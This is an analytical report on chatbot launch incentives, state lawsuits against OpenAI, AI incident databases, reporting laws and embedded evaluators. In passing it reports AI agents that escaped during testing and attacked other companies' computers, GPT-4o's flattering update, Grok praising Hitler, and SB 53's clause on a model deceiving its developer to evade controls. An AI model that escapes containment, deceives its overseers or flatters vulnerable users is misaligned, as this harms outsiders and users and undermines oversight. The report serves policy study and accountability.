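OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that no system could be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced a version for teenagers with parental controls. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Levy that the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). This request serves OpenAI's interests as a defendant, but it has some merit under the decision rule, because a safety requirement that applies to every company lets each of them test for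 longer without losing customers to a rival that doesn't.

Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October, seeking to make it keep minors off ChatGPT and get approval for every new model from an evaluator chosen by the court. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton, the attorney general, blamed the harm on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". Paxton was then running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok. Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok's sexualised images. The allegations may still be true, but these circumstances are a reason to wait for the evidence.

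OpenAI might lose a lot of money in Texas's lawsuit, which seeks $10,000 per violation, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026). In the nearest precedent, Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on its social networks. At Texas's rate, a court would have to find 1.8 million violations to reach that sum, so the total depends heavily on whether the court counts users, conversations or advertisements.

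OpenAI's gains have been far larger. Its valuation rose from about $17 billion to over $1.4 trillion in four years, according to the Texas petition described in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). An $18 billion settlement would equal about 1.3% of the later valuation. Launching early can explain only part of the increase, but a tenth of the increase would cover seven such settlements.

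Companies also have a reason to launch early because the benefits come sooner than any penalties. A successful chatbot attracts users within days, but the first state to sue OpenAI did so three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and no court has yet ruled on the states' claims. An executive who expects to leave before a court awards damages has little personal reason to consider them.

This delay may be shrinking. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan sees attorneys general as newly willing to act quickly against AI developers. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that the firm representing Kentucky in its chatbot case also helped lead the litigation over opioids and social media addiction. These lawyers can reuse much of a method that has already worked against other industries.

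### Learning by release

Executives at Microsoft and Meta defended their early launches by arguing that the public finds problems that a company's own tests miss. Google's advertisement supports their argument, since several people at Google presumably approved the video, yet outsiders found the mistake within two days.

The second part of the argument is that it is best to make mistakes with a weak system. Tay, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica upset people and embarrassed their makers, but no one is known to have died because of them. OpenAI releases gradually stronger systems so that the company and the public can adjust to each one, an approach it calls *iterative deployment*. If every company had kept its chatbots private until 2026, people would have met a far more capable system without any experience of how chatbots go wrong. Public releases have given lawyers, for example, good reason to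 know that a chatbot may invent a court decision.

This is a strong argument for small early demos, but it weakens as the number of users grows. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users when OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o, and some of them were relying on it in a crisis. The company learned a lot from the update, but its users bore much of the risk. Unlike people in a medical trial, who agree to take part and are monitored, a teenager who asks a chatbot about suicide has not agreed to an experiment, and neither have the teenager's parents.

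California made a similar objection when it sued OpenAI in November 2026, although that case concerns software agents that escaped during testing and attacked other companies' computers. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. The agents were not a public product, so the case shows that a company's tests can harm outsiders even without a launch.

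A company also learns from public exposure only if somebody records what happened and changes the product. SimSimi's maker saw for years that users were teaching the chatbot to insult people, but kept the teaching function. The public exposed Grok's faults in February and May 2025, and Grok praised Hitler in July. Microsoft tested Sydney with users in India, one of whom described the problem on the company's own website eleven weeks before the launch.

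An executive could reasonably add the value of learning from a launch to G, but only after multiplying that value by the chance that the company will act on what it learns. Suppose fixing all the faults revealed by a public launch would be worth $60 million to the company. If each fix is worth the same amount and the company makes one in four of them, the launch is worth an extra $15 million. A company that has assigned no one to read complaints should add close to zero.

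### Launches with little to gain

Some failed launches were not driven by competition. New York City kept a chatbot online that told business owners to break the law, though it was in no danger of losing those businesses to a city with a better chatbot. Microsoft's Santa chatbot, which made obscene remarks, was a seasonal novelty. Meta earned nothing from Galactica's demo and could have spent three more weeks testing it with scientists without losing much. It may have hoped for prestige, but it is hard to see why that depended on launching in mid-November. We can always keep the incentive explanation by assuming a hidden benefit, but then it no longer predicts anything.

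The rule also explains why companies rush better than it explains why they skip safeguards that take almost no time. Bard's advertisers could have checked the claim about the telescope in five minutes. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft about strange answers, and Microsoft could have capped Bing Chat's conversations without delaying the launch. A company that cared only about money would have taken both precautions, because they lower p and barely change G.

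Companies with good intentions can also misjudge the risk, because the rule uses their own estimates of p and C. After its stress tests and its success in China, Microsoft evidently thought Tay was very unlikely to fail. Anthony Garvan, whose small web game had learned racial slurs from a handful of users two years earlier, would have put the chance of failure much higher. Memory and incentives are therefore connected, because an executive weighing the risk of a launch has to base the estimate on somebody's experience of an earlier one.

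## Incident databases and reporting rules, 2018–2026

A chatbot maker that has never had a serious failure has to estimate its risk from other companies' failures. Since about 2018, researchers have collected such failures in public lists, and governments have more recently begun requiring companies to report some of them. Neither the lists nor the required reports have yet provided much of the detail that Microsoft left out of its account of Tay, such as which check was missing.

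### From private lists to public databases

Individuals kept most of the early incident lists. McGregor, who introduced the AI Incident Database in 2020, named three people who already kept their own on Google Docs or GitHub: Catherine Olsson, who worked in technology; Patrick Hall, in legal practice; and Charlie Pownall, in reputation management. Anyone who wanted to know what had gone wrong with a certain kind of product had to look through their links.

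McGregor blamed repeated failures on the lack of a "collective memory", which the database was meant to supply. It began with more than 1,000 articles from the popular, trade and academic press, and it groups articles about the same event under one number, so everything about Tay is under incident 6. McGregor hoped that product managers, risk officers and engineers would search it while planning a product. For example, a manager working on video recommendations for children would find that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate content, and could plan to prevent the same failure.

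The database was a project of the Partnership on AI. Technology companies fund the Partnership and share its board with non-profit groups. Its members often disagreed, so the database has no analysis of its own, and outsiders add the categories and summaries. This avoids disputes, but a product manager who looks up Tay finds 28 articles and no conclusion about what Microsoft did wrong.

Pownall's list grew into the AIAAIC Repository, whose initials stand for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. In May 2024 it held 905 entries and the AI Incident Database held 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Anyone can submit entries to either database, but submission is voluntary and unrewarded. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for reports of harm. A smaller collection,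 the AI Vulnerability Database, listed only about 40 weaknesses in AI systems when *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) described it.

The AI Incident Database calls a recurrence a *variant*, which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes as an event whose causes, harms and system characteristics resemble those of an earlier incident. Editors can compare harms from news reports, but the causes are often unknown. The definition may also be too strict for learning about steps that developers omitted. Grok praised Hitler because of its instructions, while many of Tay's worst tweets probably came from a repeat command, so the two may not count as variants. Yet a few hours of hostile testing would probably have exposed both faults.

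### What aviation has

McGregor's main model was aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor credits the shared record of accidents with only part of that fall. The American database lets people search by aircraft, weather and phase of flight, and it includes the investigators' report once it is finished. It also covers events that hurt nobody, such as a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. Aviation classes such a fire as an "incident", or as an "accident" if it burns the crew.

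Independent investigators probably matter more than the database. After a plane crash, specialists who don't work for the airline can examine the wreckage, maintenance records and flight recorders. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed, only Microsoft could read the logs, and it decided how much to disclose.

Pilots also have good reason to report their own mistakes. In the United States they can describe a near miss confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the report. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. An engineer who sees a chatbot say something dangerous in a test has nowhere similar to send the transcript. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

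One AI failure did get an aviation-style investigation. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, transport authorities published detailed reports. The researcher Carl Macrae used these and other public sources to identify 24 sources of risk, including organizational and cultural ones. News articles about Tay don't contain enough detail for a similar analysis.

McGregor's other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which in 2020 contained 141,076 publicly known software security flaws. Each flaw has a number, so people can be sure they are discussing the same one, and other services use the numbers to identify the flaws when rating how serious they are. The system suits software because a flaw usually belongs to a particular program, and a company can check whether it uses that program. A chatbot's tendency to agree with hateful users is much harder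 to identify precisely. Tay's repeat command, however, would have suited such a list because any developer could have checked for the same fault in a minute.

### What the press reports leave out

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025 to examine what people can learn from it. They agree with earlier critics that press reports contain too little technical detail to help developers avoid the same mistakes.

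The database's editors had tried to fill this gap with accounts from the companies. In 2023 they began tagging *responses*, meaning public statements in which a company that built or ran a system acknowledged the incident. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these reports did not meet the editors' definition. Many described the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, often by blaming somebody else.

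Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. They included Peter Lee's post on Tay, a report on a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy, and Google's statement about its Gemini chatbot, which had drawn racially diverse Nazis. According to Richards and colleagues, these companies promised to improve but did not explain what they were learning or what they would do differently. No company seemed to have sent a response to the database itself. (OpenAI published its much fuller account of the GPT-4o update after the researchers had downloaded their data.)

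Richards and colleagues nonetheless consider the database valuable as a record of how people react to failures. They found that responses were more common when nobody knew who had built or run the system than when one known organization had done both. Incidents with one known organization in both roles made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or run the system made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes. After pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of girls there, parents organized meetings, the police investigated, and the state committed to drafting new laws.

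Large technology companies tended to respond seriously to harmed users only when a regulator had power over them. No regulation applied to Tay, and Microsoft responded with a blog post. When Microsoft harmed another organization in a different incident, it opened a formal inquiry within a month. These patterns rest on small numbers (29% of 48 incidents is only 14), and a few prolific volunteers chose much of what is in the database. But the pattern partly fits Lee Luda, whose maker changed how it asked for consent after a regulator ruled against it.

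Richards and colleagues also criticize Lee's post for making an avoidable choice sound like the obvious next step by calling Twitter the "logical place for us to engage with a massive group of users".

### Whether developers look

There is little direct evidence that chatbot developers consult incident databases before a launch. McGregor reported early requests to collaborate from accounting firms, consultancies, law firms and academics, but mentioned none from a team building a product. In early 2026, Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, and 95% said they would use other people's estimates of incident trends if the methods were sound. Their paper lists uses such as government research, advocacy and justifying spending on governance, but not deciding whether a product is ready.

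*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at Google with a tool that shows past incidents to people who make AI products by writing instructions for a language model. The tool compares the meaning of the instructions with that of more than 3,000 reports in the AI Incident Database and displays headlines from up to 30 of the most similar. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use the product and how it might harm them or others.

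The 42 participants, all Google employees, first listed possible harms of an email summarizer without help. They then practised on a different product, using one of two versions of Farsight or a document of existing guidance, and finally listed harms of an article summarizer on their own. Those who had practised with Farsight named 2.4 or 3.0 more harms than at first, depending on the version, while those who had used the document named about as many as before. The extra harms were no more likely or severe on average, and raters often disagreed about them.

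The experiment can't show how much the incident reports contributed, because participants also saw the language model's suggestions. They rated the panel of past incidents lower than Farsight's other features. Some said the incidents had little to do with their task, and some did not want to spend time reading articles. In an earlier study of ten employees for the same project, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms when writing instructions. One engineer admitted to using compliance tools only when required. If that attitude is common, a voluntary database will mostly attract people who already worry about harm.

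*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people who build software on ready-made AI models and a survey of 86. Most knew what could go wrong, but they often did too little about it when preparing a project and choosing a model, partly because they had no concrete guidelines. These are the developers' own accounts and may overstate their awareness, but they fit the history of chatbots since 2020. The makers of Lee Luda and BlenderBot 3 already knew about Tay, so looking it up in an incident database would have told them nothing new. A database could have helped them more with obscure cases such as Bot or Not?, whose developer had found a partial remedy.

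### What companies must report

A legal duty could draw out details that companies don't volunteer, but its effect depends on which events count.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A company has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

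These deadlines will presumably have little practical effect before December 2027. An amending law published in July 2026 kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 but allowed exceptions, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Article 73 concerns "high-risk" systems, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains, and the amendment delayed the rules for these. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into certain products that EU safety law already regulates.

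The Act has a separate reporting duty for makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which matters more for chatbots. The amendment also made the EU's AI Office the only supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The office will receive serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An office that reads reports from several chatbot makers could notice when two of them make the same mistake, even if they wouldn't tell each other.

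California's law, known as SB 53, applies to developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models and requires them to report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues set out its four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
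- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days to report to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to report to an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. An earlier version would have counted only disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused a billion dollars of damage.

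### Four old failures under the new definitions

None of these rules existed when Tay, Lee Luda, Galactica and Bing Chat failed. The table covers the hypothetical case in which each failed in the same way after the rules took effect, in a place where they apply. The AI Act covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's definition is similar to the EU's but also includes harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual property rights.

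| Failure | AI Incident Database | OECD incident | EU serious incident | California or New York critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Yes | Probably, as harm to communities | Doubtful | No |
| Lee Luda | Yes | Yes, as a breach of privacy law | Yes, if it broke EU privacy law | No |
| Galactica | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Bing Chat | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |

AIAAIC would probably also accept all four, because it includes sudden public crises that could cause harm.

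Lee Luda fits the EU definition best, since it exposed personal data and privacy is a fundamental right. But Scatter Lab would probably not have had to report the failure under the AI Act, because a bot that chats for fun is not obviously a high-risk system and Luda's small model was far less powerful than the leading ones. The company might have had to notify a privacy regulator instead, because EU data protection law has its own rule on breaches of personal data.

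Tay's case is doubtful. Its tweets were hateful, but it is unclear which EU obligation Microsoft would have broken. Bing Chat insulted users and told a married reporter that he was unhappy, which is unpleasant but not serious harm to health. The AI Office would now supervise such a chatbot, but Microsoft would not have to report those conversations to the office. Galactica's invented references could have misled a scientist, but no one is known to have been seriously harmed by them in the three days the demo was online.

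The AI laws would probably not have required a report on any of these four failures, although all of them made international news. The laws cover some newer harms better. If a chatbot's advice contributed to a user's suicide, the death could fall under the EU definition, which includes indirect causes. In California, the same death would not count unless it also involved a catastrophic risk, a loss of control, or the theft of or tampering with a model's weights.

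Specialists already disagree about which incidents the EU AI Act requires companies to report. In September, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) said that the Act may not have required a report OpenAI had made. In October, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argued that a company had to report an incident like the one between OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but might not have to report future ones. The European Commission can also question companies itself, as it did in November when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

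### Near misses and embarrassments

Legislators have good reason to leave most rude or foolish replies out of reporting rules. Scatter Lab's app Zeta had 2.3 billion conversations a month in 2025. If one conversation in a million counted as a near miss, that app alone would produce 2,300 reports a month for someone to read.

But a minor failure can reveal the same omission as a serious one. Deepa Gupta's argument with Sydney did little harm, and it was the best available warning about Bing Chat. The AI Incident Database could count it as a near harm if someone submitted it, but it is not an incident under the EU's definition. California's clause on deception covers an event that raises the risk of catastrophe even if it has not yet hurt anyone, but it would not cover a bot that calls a user paranoid.

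Users like Gupta also notice failures that companies' software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some researchers therefore want companies to report every incident and near miss. A narrower rule might cover most of the important failures. A company could report each new kind of failure once, when it first appears in a trial, with a rough count of how often it happens. Under that rule, Gupta's complaint would have led to one short report. Regulators would still have to decide when two failures are of the same kind, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

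Companies using the European Commission's template report what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave firm conclusions for a later report. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies also keep records of their safeguards and of who approved what, so investigators can tell whether a management decision contributed to the incident. For GPT-4o, such records might have shown how many testers objected and who overruled them, which OpenAI did not say.

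### What companies disclose, and whom they let in

Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety policies of 11 AI companies. Six clearly describe a channel for reporting problems: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Meta's and xAI's policies mention none. About half describe a dedicated process for responding to incidents, and OpenAI mentions a response plan without saying how it works. Companies may do more or less in practice than their published policies describe.

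Microsoft now requires its product teams to have a repeatable process for collecting users' feedback and dealing with problems that arise after release. If that process covers trials in other countries and posts on the support forum, it would catch complaints like Gupta's, but it would not give Google or OpenAI access to Microsoft's findings.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential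 information and ask them to delay publication.

METR now works inside both companies, so its staff could recognize a mistake at one that they had already seen at the other. An evaluator who isn't allowed to reveal the first company's secrets could still suggest a test to the second. Even a redacted report could help other developers if it explains which check failed. Without that detail, readers will learn about as much as they did from Lee's account of Tay.

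METR's staff work inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Anthropic likened them to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot send them away. OpenAI's evaluators each work within an agreed scope, so they may never look at a fault like flattery if it falls outside it. The arrangements are only weeks old, and it is too early to tell whether one company has learned from another.

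### Why companies keep quiet

A company that explains its failure pays most of the cost, while its rivals get most of the benefit. Suppose a detailed post-mortem costs the company that publishes it $5 million in lawsuits and bad press, and saves each of ten rivals $2 million. The rivals would save $20 million in total, but the company would lose $5 million, so it stays silent. If all 11 companies published one, each would pay $5 million and save $20 million. This is the best economic argument for a reporting rule that applies to everyone.

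Liability is probably the most serious cost. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that some of its testers had felt something was off. Six months later, lawyers suing the company alleged that it had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings. The lawyers may not have relied on that admission, but any company's legal department can see how useful such a document would be to plaintiffs.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for not reporting failures than companies might claim. OpenAI explained that a new training signal had rewarded flattery, but it did not reveal how much weight it gave to each signal. xAI published lines from Grok's instructions. Another company can learn from such disclosures which test to run, but not how to build the model.

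Describing a weakness can also help attackers. Software companies therefore ask people who find a flaw to report it privately, so they can fix it before anyone publishes the details. Lee may have had this risk in mind when he declined to describe the attack on Tay. But users had posted the repeat command on 4chan before Microsoft shut the bot down, so the people most likely to misuse it already knew about it. Once Tay was permanently offline, Microsoft could have explained the oversight without exposing the bot to attack.

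Fear of bad publicity gives a company much more reason to hide a near miss than a famous failure, because the public has already seen screenshots of the failure but may never learn about the near miss.

Besides sparing pilots a penalty, American aviation law keeps the safety board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, so an airline can cooperate with less fear that those conclusions will decide the case against it. A similar rule for chatbots might encourage franker accounts, but it would also take a useful document away from a family trying to prove that a company ignored its own testers. In aviation, victims' lawyers can still gather the underlying facts themselves.
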